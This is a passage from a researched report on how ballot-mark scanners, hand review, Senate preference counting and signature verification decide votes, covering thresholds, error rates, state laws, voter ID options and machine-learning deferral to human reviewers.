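| Vote | 35% or more | 20% or more |

The latest version of the state's rule, the Georgia State Election Board's *Definition of Vote* (2026), keeps the 10 and 20 percent thresholds.

### A faint tick that nobody reviews

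Suppose each target contains 1,000 pixels, and a voter ticks one candidate for governor with a pen that is running dry. The tick touches 130 pixels, but 50 of them are pale enough to turn white when the scanner reduces the image to pure black and white, as Georgia's central scanners did. The remaining 80 pixels make a fill of 8 percent, which is below the lower threshold, so the software records the contest as blank.

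Whether a person reviews the ballot depends on the voter's other marks. If the voter pressed harder in the other contests and those ticks measure 21 and 24 percent, the software counts both as votes and does not send the ballot to a reviewer. If one of them measures 17 percent, the software sends the ballot to a reviewer for that contest, and a reviewer who looks over the whole page may notice the tick for governor. The voter's choice for governor may therefore count only because the voter made an unclear mark in another contest.

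The same mark can also give different results on different scans. Jeanne Dufort, who served on a review panel in Morgan County, Georgia, fed one test ballot through a precinct scanner in four orientations, and the scanner flagged ambiguous marks in a different set of contests each time. She then fed it in the same way five times and got five different results. Eric Coomer, Dominion's director of security, told the court that readings vary by "plus or minus ten percent", so a mark might measure 12.5 percent on one scan and 11.9 percent on the next. Moving a threshold changes which marks get inconsistent results but cannot prevent the inconsistency.

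Experts also disagreed about image quality. Harri Hursti, who testified for the voters, wanted the central scanners to record colour or shades of grey at 300 dots per inch instead of black and white at 200. Coomer replied that resolution was not the problem, because the missed marks were clearly visible in the saved images. His reply fits the Fulton County ballots he was discussing, where a lower threshold could have caught those marks. But in another exhibit, the precinct scanner's image was missing several marks altogether, so no threshold could have caught them.

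### Choosing the thresholds

Before changing the settings, Georgia's Center for Election Systems compared several pairs of thresholds using 100 test ballots. Each ballot had three contests, which testers marked with ticks, crosses, dots and partly filled ovals in different inks. On some ballots they circled or underlined the candidate's name instead.

| Result for each ballot | 12% and 35% | 12% and 20% | 10% and 20% |
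|---|---|---|---|
| All three contests read as votes | 53 | 70 | 71 |
| At least one contest ambiguous | 38 | 19 | 21 |
| Completely blank | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Overvote | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the change came from lowering the upper threshold, which cut the number of ballots needing review from 47 to 30, mainly by letting the software count more marks without human review. Lowering the bottom threshold then took three ballots out of the blank group. Of the seven ballots still in that group, five had a circled or underlined name and no ink in the oval, and two had marks in red, which the scanner was set to ignore.

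The number of blank ballots rose from nine to ten when only the upper threshold had changed, probably because of variation between scans. The test also had no category for an important type of error, a ballot with two readable contests and one that the software wrongly recorded as blank, as happens with the faint tick for governor. Because the testers made unusual marks on purpose, the results don't show how often real voters make them.

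The Brennan Center (2020), a law and policy institute, had urged Georgia to use thresholds of 5 and 25 percent with ovals printed in red, a combination Colorado used on the same scanners. A scanner that ignores red measures only the voter's ink, whereas a black outline adds to the fill by an amount that varies with the paper and the printing. For black ovals, the Brennan Center suggested starting from 9 and 35 percent, based on practice in Boulder County, Colorado. It argued that a wider band between the thresholds would miss fewer real votes and count fewer stray marks, because people would review more of both. A scanner that ignores red also misses votes marked in red pen, but Georgia's central scanners already did so with black ovals.

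A wider band gives review panels more work. Chris Harvey, Georgia's elections director, said that reviewing every stray mark would delay the results. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the board adopted its rule by three votes to one, and that members in the majority worried about overwhelming the panels. Totenberg accepted that a very low threshold might flag thousands of contests that voters had left blank, but she found no evidence from any county about how much work this would create. The state's own test did not provide that evidence either, because it had not tried a threshold below 10 percent.

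Totenberg concluded that the voters were likely to win their claim about the scanners. Absentee voting had already begun, so she asked for proposals instead of ordering new settings for November 2020. She received one proposal but never ruled on it. Judge Grant (2022) explained in *Curling v. Raffensperger* that the federal appeals court therefore had no order to review and dismissed that part of the state's appeal.

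### What people review

Under Dominion's standard settings, three types of ballot go to adjudication: those with ambiguous marks, those with overvotes (more choices than the contest allows) and those that are completely blank.

| Problem | What happens in Georgia |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous mark | A vote review panel decides |
| Overvote | A vote review panel decides |
| Completely blank ballot | The software sets it aside for review |
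| One blank contest | Nobody reviews it unless the ballot has another problem |
| Write-in vote | A person has to read the name, because the scanner does not interpret handwriting |
| Damaged ballot, or marks that stop the scanner working properly | Staff copy the votes onto a new ballot and scan that |

In Clarke County, Georgia, a bipartisan panel reviewed about 350 of some 15,000 absentee ballots from the June 2020 primary. Adam Shirley, one of its members, described the process in a sworn statement. The screen showed the whole ballot, with a red outline around each contest that needed a decision. The software highlighted a mark in green if it had counted it and in yellow if it had classed it as ambiguous. The panel decided whether the voter's intent was clear and, if so, what it was. A simple majority was enough, but every decision was unanimous. Most of the ambiguous marks were ticks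 and crosses.

In Georgia, a voter must have indicated a choice "clearly and without question" for the vote to count. If a stray mark has made the scanner report an overvote, the panel ignores the stray mark and counts the proper vote. If a voter fills in a candidate's oval and also writes in the same name, the candidate gets one vote. A tick, a cross or a circled name can count even though the instructions say to fill in the oval. When a reviewer finds a clear mark that differs from the scanner's result, the mark overrides that result. A tick that fills 8 percent of the oval can therefore be a valid vote, even though the same rule requires the scanner to treat it as no vote.

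In its contract with Georgia, Dominion promised a log of these decisions. After each one, the software adds the user's name, the action, and the date and time to the ballot image, below the record of the scanner's original reading. An auditor can see which votes people changed. But a single user's name does not show that both party representatives agreed, and the log as described has no field for the reason behind a decision.

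In practice, panels could be less careful than the procedure intended. Rhonda Martin, who observed panels in Fulton County in August 2020, said that members worked from a low-resolution black-and-white image and sometimes seemed to forget to confer. Three of the ten ballots she watched them review appeared completely blank. The panel accepted the first of these as blank without asking to see the paper, although a ballot marked in red ink would have looked the same on that screen.

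### Copied ballots in *Ward v. Jackson*

Tears, stains or extra marks can prevent a scanner from reading a ballot. The Arizona Daily Star reported that in Maricopa County, a bipartisan group then examines the ballot. Arizona law requires staff to make a copy in front of witnesses and label it a duplicate. Staff record the same serial number on the duplicate and the original so that anyone checking the work can compare them.

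A lawsuit over the 2020 presidential election was an unusually good test of this copying. Kelli Ward, who chaired the Arizona Republican Party, contested Joe Biden's win in the state, and witnesses said they had seen copying errors in Maricopa County. The county had 27,869 duplicated ballots with a presidential vote. The two sides compared 1,626 randomly chosen ones with the originals and found nine errors, according to the Arizona Supreme Court's decision in *Ward v. Jackson* (2020). Correcting them would have given Donald Trump seven more votes and Biden two.

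Ward's side put the error rate at 0.55 percent (nine in 1,626), and Arizona's secretary of state put it at no more than 0.37 percent (six in 1,626). The court estimated that these rates would mean a net gain for Trump of 153 or 103 votes across all the duplicates. Those figures are estimates of total errors, because they do not subtract the errors that hurt Biden. The net gain in the sample was five votes, which scales up to about 86. If every error had also given the vote to the other candidate, correcting them would change the margin by about 171.

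Biden led by 10,457 votes, so none of these versions comes close to changing the result. Copying errors would have had to shift the margin by more than a third of the number of duplicated ballots. The seven-to-two split also isn't good evidence of bias, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 18 percent of the time if each error were equally likely to hurt either candidate.

The result applies only to copying. Someone had already noticed that each of these ballots needed attention, so the sample could not include votes that a scanner missed on ballots it processed normally.

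### What rescans and hand counts found

The Clarke County panel found missed votes by accident. While looking at whole ballots to decide the flagged contests, its members saw clear marks in other contests that had no highlighting. They told the county's election board, which ordered a rescan of the absentee ballots from five of the county's 24 precincts. The software flagged 76 of the 2,665 ballots. The panel agreed unanimously that the software had also failed to count 35 votes on 12 of those 76.

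Shirley called this a high rate of missed votes, since 12 is nearly 16 percent of 76. That percentage cannot be applied to the other 2,589 ballots, because voters who make one unclear mark are more likely to make another. The panel did not look at those ballots, so some of them may also have had missed votes. At least 12 of the 2,665 ballots, or 0.45 percent, therefore had at least one missed vote under the old 12 and 35 percent settings.

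Dufort estimated that Morgan County's panel also found about 20 clear votes recorded as blank contests while reviewing some 150 of 3,000 mail ballots. She asked the county's election board to have the rest checked, but it refused. A Dominion technician in Clarke County confirmed that the software had measured such marks but was set not to count or flag them.

By contrast, Maricopa's official hand count after the November 2020 election found no difference from the machine totals. Workers counted 5,000 early ballots and the Election Day ballots from 2 percent of the vote centres. If the 5,000 ballots had been drawn one by one at random, finding no errors would suggest an error rate below about 0.06 percent in any one contest. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because the workers compared totals, in which a vote wrongly added to a candidate can cancel one wrongly missed.

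The two results are compatible. The Georgia figure covers every contest on a ballot, and many voters there were marking paper for the first time in decades. The Clarke County panel examined only the ballots on which the software had already found a problem. Together, the results suggest that a scanner can be very accurate overall and still repeatedly miss the votes of people who mark their ballots unusually.

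### How well people agree about unclear marks

The unanimous decisions in Clarke and Morgan counties suggest that people can easily interpret many marks that software cannot reliably interpret, such as a tick beside one name and nothing beside the others. But the panel members talked to each other before deciding, so they might not have agreed if each had judged the ballots alone. The parties in *Ward v. Jackson* could not agree on an error rate even with both versions of each ballot in front of them.

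This lack of an agreed answer also makes software hard to train and test. Mahmood and colleagues note that no standard collection of marks with accepted labels exists, and that the rules on voter intent vary from place to place. They built one collection from 42,679 images of ovals, all either blank or filled, and another that added 423,703 artificial marks close to the boundary between blank and filled. All the labels came from an optical scanner, so software trained on them would learn to reproduce that scanner's decisions, including any that misread what voters meant.

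A newer version includes artificial ticks, crosses, scribbles and the small dots that a resting pen leaves. People at the University of Connecticut's voting centre labelled these by hand, according to *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026). Hand labelling is closer to what a review panel does, although a panel judges the whole ballot rather than a single oval. A dot beside one candidate could be a vote if the voter used dots throughout, or an accident if the voter's other marks are all filled ovals.

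Mahmood and colleagues cite earlier research in which a neural network classified marks with up to 99.9 percent accuracy. At that rate, a ballot with 100 ovals would have a 9.5 percent chance of at least one error (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), assuming errors are independent. Accuracy figures also depend on how many easy cases a test contains. In the collection of blank and filled ovals, 83 percent are blank, so a program that called every oval blank would be 83 percent accurate. A more useful test would report results separately for ticks, crosses and faint marks. Mahmood and colleagues also showed that small printed alterations could make neural networks misclassify marks, which is a security risk.

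Researchers are also using machine vision to look for fraud. *MarkMatch* (2025) describes a system that searches batches of ballots for marks that the same person seems to have made. It ranks the matches for auditors and highlights the similarities. A match is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove ballot stuffing, because a helper may lawfully mark ballots for several people who cannot hold a pen.

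An amendment that took effect in Georgia on 10 August 2026 requires votes in the official count to come directly from the paper ballot, not from an image exported from the certified system. This rules out official counts by software that works from exported images, but review panels may still make their decisions on screen.

### Reading handwritten numbers in Australia

Australian Senate voters number their choices in order of preference, so software has to read handwritten numbers. A voter can rank parties "above the line" or individual candidates "below the line". Counting proceeds in rounds. If a voter's first choice is eliminated, the ballot moves to the voter's next choice still in the race. If a candidate gets more votes than needed to win, that candidate's ballots also move on, at a reduced value.

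People have a much larger role in Australian Senate counts than in American scanning. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Central Senate Scrutiny* (2024) explains that software first reads the numbers and refers unclear papers to an operator. Another operator then types in the preferences from every paper without seeing the earlier result. If the two versions differ, the commission's staff decide. Candidates' appointed observers, called scrutineers, can watch and raise challenges.

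This second entry catches mistakes the software doesn't flag as well as ones it does. If the software reads a 7 as a 1, the operator will probably type 7 and expose the error. It helps less when a person would misread the number in the same way.

By law, auditors must also compare a sample of papers with the electronic data. Blom, Stark and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count*, explained that scrutineers alone are not enough because they can watch the screens but cannot see whether a scanner has altered an image or whether the system has stored the right numbers. The paper recommended finalising the electronic record of each batch before choosing papers at random in public, for example with dice, so that faulty or malicious software could not single out the sampled papers and record only those correctly.

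In 2025 the accounting firm EY checked 11,408 of the 16.4 million Senate papers. It found 44 exceptions, its term for ballots whose scanned image or electronic data did not match the paper. Seven concerned the image and 37 concerned the voter's preferences. After weighting by state, EY's *Senate Ballot Paper Assurance* (2025) estimated a national exception rate of 0.44 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 0.33 to 0.58 percent).

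| Error in the recorded preferences | Papers |
|---|---|
| Sequence of preferences cut short | 16 |
| Wrong number recorded, with no effect on the count | 9 |
| Sequence continued too far | 6 |
| Valid vote treated as invalid | 4 |
| Above-the-line vote used instead of the below-the-line vote | 1 |
| Invalid vote treated as valid | 1 |

Nine of the 37 exceptions had no effect on the count, and in four of the seven image cases staff had followed the procedure for damaged papers and recorded the preferences correctly. Leaving out those 13 and applying the same weights gives an error rate of about 0.33 percent, or about 54,000 papers nationally. These errors remained after at least one person had entered every preference by hand.

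The estimate has two weaknesses. When an exception depended on how to interpret handwriting, EY took advice from the commission, whose work it was checking. An independent reader might have counted more errors, although the commission knows its own rules best. EY also drew five papers from each chosen batch, but its intervals for individual states match the standard formula for papers drawn one at a time. If errors occur in groups, perhaps because one operator made many of them, those intervals are too narrow.

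### Why random errors can favour one party

Blom, Conway and colleagues (2020) showed in *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* that random errors may not cancel out. Under the rules used in 2016 and 2019, a valid below-the-line vote needed each number from 1 to 6 exactly once, while an above-the-line vote needed only a single 1. One misread digit was therefore much more likely to invalidate a below-the-line vote.

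Suppose the system misreads 0.5 percent of digits. In a simplified calculation, an above-the-line vote has a 0.5 percent chance of becoming invalid, because only the 1 has to be right. A below-the-line vote needs six correct digits, so the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.995⁶, or about 3 percent. Although every digit is equally likely to be misread, a candidate whose supporters often vote below the line loses a larger share of their votes.

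This mattered in Tasmania in 2016, where Nick McKim of the Greens beat Kate McCulloch of One Nation to the last seat by 141 votes. About 30 percent of the ballots that ranked McKim above McCulloch were marked below the line, compared with 19 percent of those that ranked McCulloch higher. At the two rates above, McKim would lose 1.24 percent of the ballots that ranked him higher, and McCulloch would lose 0.96 percent of hers.

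Blom and colleagues added random errors to the published ballots and repeated the count 1,000 times at each error rate. With no errors, McKim always won. The result began to shift as errors increased, and McCulloch won consistently at an error rate of 1 percent per digit. When the researchers required only one valid preference for both types of vote, most of the bias disappeared. Errors also shortened long lists of preferences, which hurt McCulloch more than McKim, but that effect was too weak to reverse the result.

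The real error rate was probably lower than the rates that gave McCulloch the seat. An official check of 1,510 papers in 2016 had found four errors, which Blom and colleagues converted to 0.04 percent per digit. In 2019, 15 of their colleagues looked up their own votes in the published data, and three each found one wrong preference. That implied an error rate of 0.13 percent, including any mistakes by the voters. Given the small samples, the plausible range was 0.01 to 0.38 percent.

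The simulation also treated the published ballots as correct, although they already contained some errors. If the argument is right, McKim had probably already lost votes to those errors, and he still won. The Tasmanian case therefore shows that errors could change the result of a close election, but it gives no reason to think that the wrong candidate won the seat. It was the only one of the 16 state and territory contests in the two elections whose winners changed at any error rate up to 1 percent.

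The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Senate Election 2025* (2025) put the chance that errors had changed the last seat in New South Wales, Victoria or Western Australia at almost zero. Its formula assumes that errors do not systematically favour anyone, which Blom and colleagues question. For New South Wales, the conclusion holds up reasonably well without that assumption. The last winner led by 17,326 votes, and the upper end of EY's estimate for the state is 57,535 exceptions. To close the gap, errors would have had to favour the winner by a net 17,326 votes, or 30 percent of that upper figure. The bias in Tasmania was far smaller. The bureau's calculation covers only the last two candidates, however, and errors in a close earlier elimination could still affect who those two are.

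The same reasoning applies to filled ovals. Totenberg suspected that Georgia's scanner settings hurt older voters most, because they had learned to mark earlier ballots with ticks and crosses. She had no figures, but even a small difference could matter in a close race. If two candidates each receive 500,000 votes, and a scanner that treats identical marks the same way misses 0.6 percent of the first candidate's votes and 0.4 percent of the second's, the first candidate loses by 1,000 votes.

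### Compared with signature matching

A person rechecking a ballot is in a better position than a person rechecking a signature, because a signature is only evidence of who signed. Whether a mark counts as a vote depends on the paper ballot and the legal standard, and the reviewer can consult both. A recount can therefore correct a scanner's mistake if the election office has kept the ballots and there is time to examine them.

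*Ward v. Jackson* shows the difference. Comparing duplicated ballots with the originals revealed nine errors, each with a known effect on the candidates' totals. The parties' handwriting experts examined 100 envelope signatures and called between six and 11 of them inconclusive. They found no sign of forgery and no basis for rejecting any of them, but they could not tell from the images who had signed.

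Voters can fix, or "cure", a questioned signature, but they can't correct an unclear mark on a mail ballot because officials can't trace the anonymous ballot back to them. Only voters who scan their own ballots at a polling place have a similar chance to correct a mark. Georgia's precinct scanners returned ballots with ambiguous marks so that voters could fix them, and warned voters whose ballots were completely blank. The scanners gave no warning when only one contest appeared blank, so if one missed a faint tick for governor, it would not have alerted the voter.

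## Legal rules on when a person must decide

Georgia's scanners classify the clearest ballot marks as votes or blanks without human review, and people decide the ambiguous ones. State laws usually give signature software less authority. In California, Colorado, Nevada and Washington, the software may accept an envelope without human review of the signature, but it may not reject one.

Arizona law appears to require a person to decide even when a signature is accepted. The Arizona Legislature's *16-550.01. Signature verification; procedures; exemption; intent; definitions* describes verification as "manually comparing" signatures and requires the evaluator to be an individual. It does not mention software, so a county could presumably use match scores to sort envelopes before people examine them.

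| State | What software may decide alone | Who must find a mismatch before a challenge | Rule for doubtful signatures | Checks on software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Nothing | An evaluator, in each of two reviews | Accept if "clearly consistent"; no exact match needed | Not applicable |
| California | Acceptance | Two officials, beyond a reasonable doubt | Presume the signature is genuine | Two counties rechecked every acceptance in 2020 |
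| Colorado | Acceptance | One election judge, then two more from different parties | Disagreement counts as a match | Staff had to recheck at least 2% of acceptances in 2020 |
| Nevada | Acceptance | At least two employees | Challenge only if there is a reasonable question | Accuracy test before the election; daily recheck of at least 1% of acceptances |
| Washington | Acceptance | Staff, in a secondary review | Presume the signature is genuine | State approval and a county acceptance test |

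Requiring several reviewers to agree before rejecting a signature protects genuine voters, but it also lets more false signatures through. Suppose each reviewer independently doubts 3 percent of genuine signatures and 90 percent of false ones. Two reviewers would both doubt 0.09 percent of genuine signatures and 81 percent of false ones. Three would all doubt 0.003 percent of genuine signatures and 73 percent of false ones. Real reviewers protect genuine voters less than this because they all look at the same poor reference signature, and Colorado's second pair of reviewers look at it together.

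### Presumptions and lists of features

In Washington, reviewers must presume at every stage that the signature is the voter's. The Washington State Legislature lists what they should consider, including general appearance, fluency and the proportions of individual letters. Even when the signature matches, a rule filing by the Washington Secretary of State (2024) allows officials, in very rare cases, to refer a ballot to the canvassing board if there is clear, objective evidence of fraud beyond the signature itself, such as a confession of forgery.

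California's Elections Code presumes that the signature is genuine and treats similar characteristics as enough for a match. To reject a signature, two officials must agree, beyond a reasonable doubt, that it differs in multiple, significant and obvious respects from all those in the voter's record. In Florida, a majority of the canvassing board must find a mismatch beyond a reasonable doubt.

Taken literally, that standard is even harder to meet than the one in New Hampshire's manual. If it means 95 percent certainty, the same calculation requires a discrepancy to be more than 8,000 times as common in false signatures as in genuine ones, compared with about 443 times under New Hampshire's standard. Fresno County rejected about 2 percent of its ballots for mismatch in 2025, so its reviewers were evidently not treating the standard as a probability threshold. The standard may still make reviewers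 more lenient, to a degree that varies by office.

Arizona's statute contains no such presumption. An evaluator first examines "broad" characteristics such as spacing, proportions, spelling and the speed of writing, though a finished signature is poor evidence of speed. If these characteristics show discrepancies, the evaluator examines "local" ones, such as loops, pen lifts and the beginnings and ends of strokes. If the evaluator finds a combination of differences, the signature goes to a second review by "an evaluator", and the statute does not expressly require a different person.

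Colorado forbids a finding of mismatch based only on initials or a common nickname, such as "Bob" for "Robert". It also treats the signatures as matching if the judges in the second review disagree. The inconclusive answers in Hicklin and colleagues' handwriting test suggest that rules like this can matter as much as the reviewers' skill.

The Arizona Legislature's *16-550. Receipt of voter's ballot; cure period; tracking system* requires counties to make reasonable efforts to contact a voter whose signatures are inconsistent. If reviewers cannot verify the signature and the voter does not cure it, the county rejects it. Until the day before the election, counties must also send the political parties a daily list of voters with missing or inconsistent signatures, according to the text published by FindLaw. Party volunteers can then tell voters who have not yet heard about the problem. But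 a party has more reason to call its own supporters than voters who belong to no party, and unaffiliated voters were already at greater risk of rejection in Maricopa County.

### Testing and daily samples

Nevada counties that use software must test its accuracy before each election. The statute, reproduced by GreenInfo Network, requires the test to ensure that the device uses the same standards a person would. The Washington Administrative Code similarly uses a trained worker's judgment as the benchmark for state approval. Neither rule sets a maximum error rate, and a machine that perfectly imitated the staff would repeat their mistakes.

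Each day that a Nevada county processes mail ballots, staff must also audit at least 1 percent of the signatures the device verified and write a report, according to Justia's *2022 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2022). GreenInfo Network's *Nevada Regulations § 293.339* requires a bipartisan team to review a random sample from the previous 24 hours. If the team rejects even one signature that the device accepted, the county must immediately stop using the device and notify the secretary of state, the Washoe County Registrar of Voters explains.

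This rule is harder for large counties to meet. Suppose reviewers would reject one in every 1,000 signatures that the software accepts. If the software accepts 5,000 signatures a day, the daily sample is 50, and the county has about a 39 percent chance of failing at least one audit in ten days. If it accepts 20,000 a day, the sample is 200 and the chance is about 86 percent. The larger county could avoid this by raising its threshold, which would leave more work for staff. Its reviewers might also hesitate to reject a sampled signature because that would shut down the machine mid-count. As in Washington's state audit, a rejection would show only that people disagreed with the software, not which was right.

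Nevada applies a looser test to people. Under GreenInfo Network's *Nevada Regulations § 293.336*, clerks periodically audit employees who regularly check signatures. An employee with an "irregular acceptance or rejection rate" must be retrained or stop checking signatures. The regulation gives no figure for "irregular". Comparing employees' rates is fair only if they receive similar mixtures of envelopes.

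The U.S. Election Assistance Commission advises election offices to let software accept only nearly perfect matches and to have people check a sample of them. Products score signatures differently, so "nearly perfect" does not correspond to any particular threshold. Offices also have to choose their own sample size and acceptable error rate.

Those two choices depend on each other. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 acceptances is wrong, an office would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen acceptances and find no errors. At 50 checks a day, the smaller Nevada county in the example would need 60 days. The result would cover only errors that a reviewer can see.

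### Colorado's bill on bipartisan teams

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1080*, introduced in February 2026, would have had a bipartisan team of two, instead of a single election judge, make the first comparison. One other judge from any party, instead of the present two, would then have made the second review.

Under current law, three people must doubt a signature before the county writes to the voter. The bill as introduced would have kept that number but changed the order of review. It also kept the rule that disagreement among the judges counts as a match, so the review would apparently have ended if either member of the first team accepted the signature. The main effect would therefore have been to involve both political parties from the start, with less effect on how strict or lenient the process was.

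The bill would still have let counties with software verify a signature by device alone, so the bipartisan team would have seen only the signatures that the device could not match. In a county like Larimer, where software accepted about half the signatures in 2020, neither party's judge would have looked at that half, apart from any audit sample.

Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1080* (2026) concluded that the bill would raise counties' costs, especially where they did not use software. Savings in the second review would be small because few signatures reach it. Election judges earn about $16 an hour on average. At two or three signatures a minute, having a second person review 100,000 envelopes would take about 670 hours and cost roughly $10,700 in wages. That is modest for a large county, but the estimate excludes training, overtime and the difficulty of finding enough judges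 from both parties on the busiest days.

A House committee amended the bill and approved it 10–1 on 23 February, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For HB26-1080* (2026). An official from the Elbert County clerk's office and one of the county's commissioners spoke in favour. Three days later, the full House postponed its debate. FastDemocracy's *HB 26-1080* (2026) showed the bill still on the House calendar for 10 April, with no vote yet by either chamber.

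### Postal votes in Great Britain

Postal voters in Great Britain put their signature and date of birth on a statement that they return with the ballot. The returning officer, who runs the election locally, must check both against the voter's record for every postal vote. Software can do the first comparison. Under the Electoral Commission's guidance, the returning officer or an authorised deputy must decide whether to reject a statement that the software flags.

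A date of birth is more objective to compare than handwriting, but it gives voters another way to fail the check. Someone can write today's date by mistake, or a couple can swap statements. Because both items must match, a voter who gives the correct date still fails if the signature looks wrong. The date is also weak protection against fraud by a relative, who probably knows it.

Britain does more than most American states to keep reference signatures recent. Since October 2023, voters have had to reapply for a postal vote, with a new signature, at least every three years. Voters may apply for a waiver if they cannot sign, or cannot sign consistently, because of a disability or because they cannot read or write. But Britain has no American-style cure period for voters whose statements fail. Officials notify them after the election, which is too late to save that vote but may prevent another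 rejection.

### Showing identification in Arizona

Since 2026, Arizona voters who take their mail ballots to a voting location have been able to show identification instead of having their signatures compared. They still sign the envelope. According to the Arizona Legislature's *16-579. Procedure for obtaining ballot by elector*, an election official checks that the name and address match the registration record and stamps the envelope "ID verified", after which the ballot is ready to count.

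*Did a new voting option help speed up election results in Arizona?* (Hupka, 2026) reports that more than 75,000 voters used the option on Election Day in November 2026, about a quarter of those who dropped off mail ballots that day. A changed or shaky signature no longer matters for these voters. The option does not help people who post their ballots, and voters who do not expect a signature problem may see no reason to queue.

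Officials disagreed about whether it made the count faster, which was its main purpose. Axios (2026) reported that Maricopa County posted 99.6 percent of its July primary results within 24 hours, a county record, and that 23,400 voters there showed identification. But turnout was just under 27 percent, which would have sped up the count anyway.

The option can save little time, as it did in Pima County. About 6,000 voters there used it in the primary, roughly half of those who dropped off ballots on Election Day, according to CALÓ News' *Arizona Holds Midterm Primary Elections*, a republished Votebeat story. The county recorder, Gabriella Cázares-Kelly, estimated that checking their signatures would have taken only another hour and a half. Her staff lost time picking out the stamped envelopes, because polling places had one drop box for all mail ballots.

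The saving could be larger in a general election. Pima received more than 44,000 late mail ballots in the 2022 general election, and its staff can verify 2,500 to 3,500 signatures an hour. If half of those voters had shown identification, the office could have saved up to nine hours. If a quarter had, which is the statewide share, it would have saved between three and four and a half hours.

Voters who use the new option have to wait in line, whereas someone who relies on a signature can drop off the envelope and leave. Pima set up a separate line for the new option and Maricopa did not, which may partly explain why a larger share of Pima's voters used it in the primary. Votebeat reported that Maricopa expected to spend at least $1.07 million on tabulators and permanent staff, not including pay for three more poll workers at each voting site.

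Poll workers can also make an option seem like a requirement. Cázares-Kelly said that when workers in Pima began suggesting the option to voters, some felt singled out and several alleged racial discrimination. She told workers to stop mentioning it and put up signs instead. In October, the ACLU of Arizona (2026) wrote to Maricopa officials about two voters who had received confusing instructions at an early voting centre in Phoenix. In *Arizona ACLU says Maricopa County election workers unlawfully demanded ID*, Note (2026) described the complaint as being about workers demanding identification. Two cases do not show how common the problem was, and counts of rejected ballots do not include voters who leave because of a mistaken demand.

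The ID check also has a weakness, because Arizona accepts two documents without a photograph if both have the voter's name and address, such as a utility bill and a mailing labelled "official election material". Someone who stole a ballot packet and a bill from the same mailbox might therefore have enough ID, but would still have to appear in person before an official, which is riskier than mailing a forged envelope.

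Arizona voters rejected Proposition 144, which would have required identification for mail ballots. With 89 percent of the expected vote reported, 53 percent had voted against it, according to *Arizonans reject major changes to state's election procedures* (Hupka, 2026).

### Identification numbers

In November 2026, Nevada voters approved a constitutional amendment that affects both in-person and mail voting. Hartman (2026) explains in *Nevada Approves, California Rejects Voter ID*, an opinion column supporting the measure, that from 2028 mail voters will have to write the last four digits of their driver's licence or Social Security number beside their signature. Voters with neither number can use one that the county clerk gave them at registration. California voters rejected a similar proposal by 60.5 to 39.5 percent.

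An identification number can reduce wrongful rejections or increase them, depending on how officials use it. Suppose 0.5 percent of genuine voters fail the signature check and, independently, 1 percent write the wrong number or leave it out. If voters must pass both checks, about 1,500 in every 100,000 will fail. If they need to pass only one, five will fail. Nevada will require the number alongside the signature, while Washington lets voters use a number to cure a signature that officials have challenged.

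Many voters can fail a new identification number requirement. In Texas, officials rejected about 12 percent of mail ballots in March 2022, in the first statewide primary after the requirement took effect. The rate fell below 3 percent that November, after voters and officials had some practice. Many people do not know which number the election office has on file, and a voter who registered decades ago may have given only one of the two.

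Staff or software can check a number without judging handwriting, so two reviewers should reach the same answer. A stranger guessing four digits would succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. A relative with access to the voter's papers could copy the digits from them, and may find that easier than imitating a signature.

### Curing by phone and other proof

Colorado voters can have little time to cure a ballot by post. The county may send its letter as late as two days after Election Day, and the voter's reply must arrive within eight days of the election. That can leave six days for both to travel through the post. The county must also email the voter if it has an email address.

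Colorado voters can use a state service called TXT2Cure to confirm their ballot by phone and send a photograph of their identification. Washoe County also offers electronic curing. These methods save days, but they exclude people without a suitable phone or an identity document to photograph. Election offices may also have an outdated phone number for a voter, and voters who distrust unexpected texts may ignore a genuine one.

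A photograph of the voter's identification shows that the sender has it, but not that the sender is the voter. A relative who signed the envelope might also be able to photograph the card. Requiring a live video call would make that harder, but it would take staff time and exclude more voters.

Witnesses and notaries provide another kind of proof. *Signature Verification*, a paper from an advocacy group, opposes using either in place of signature comparison. It argues that officials cannot verify that a witness requirement was met, and that notaries often charge a fee and ask for photo identification. The first objection is too sweeping, because an election office could telephone a witness who gave a number, though it could not do this for every envelope. A voter who lives alone also has to find a witness, and if the witness forgets to add an address, the office may reject the ballot even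 though the voter made no mistake.

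## How software should hand unclear cases to people

State laws specify who must review a doubtful signature, but not how doubtful it must be before a second review does more good than harm. Machine-learning researchers study a general version of this question. They ask when a program should answer by itself and when it should pass the case to a person.

### The reject option

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of a program that can decline to answer to two papers from 1970, one of them by Chow. Researchers call this a "reject option". When a program declines to judge a signature, a person judges it instead, so the ballot has not been rejected and may well count.

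Chow's rule assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and a smaller penalty, c, to passing the case to a person. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule for a yes-or-no question.

| Probability of "yes" | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Above 1 − c | Answers "yes" |
| From c to 1 − c | Passes the case on |
| Below c | Answers "no" |

If c is 0.2, the program answers only when its confidence is above 80 percent. It doesn't need to distinguish 88 percent from 96 percent, because it answers in both cases.

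Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for passing a case to a person. In an ambiguous case, the program cannot separate the possible answers with the information it has, and more training data may not help. A signature is often ambiguous when the only reference on file is old. In a novel case, the input looks unlike anything in the training data, so the program's confidence is unreliable. Examples might be an image that cuts off half the name, or the word "deceased" where a signature should be. A match score near the threshold can reveal an ambiguous case, but detecting a novel one requires a separate check of the image, which can run before the comparison.

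### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assumes that whoever receives the case always gets it right, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out. "Learning to defer", which goes back to *Predict Responsibly* (2017), drops this assumption. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag trained programs on samples of an expert's decisions so that each program could adapt to that expert's strengths and weaknesses.

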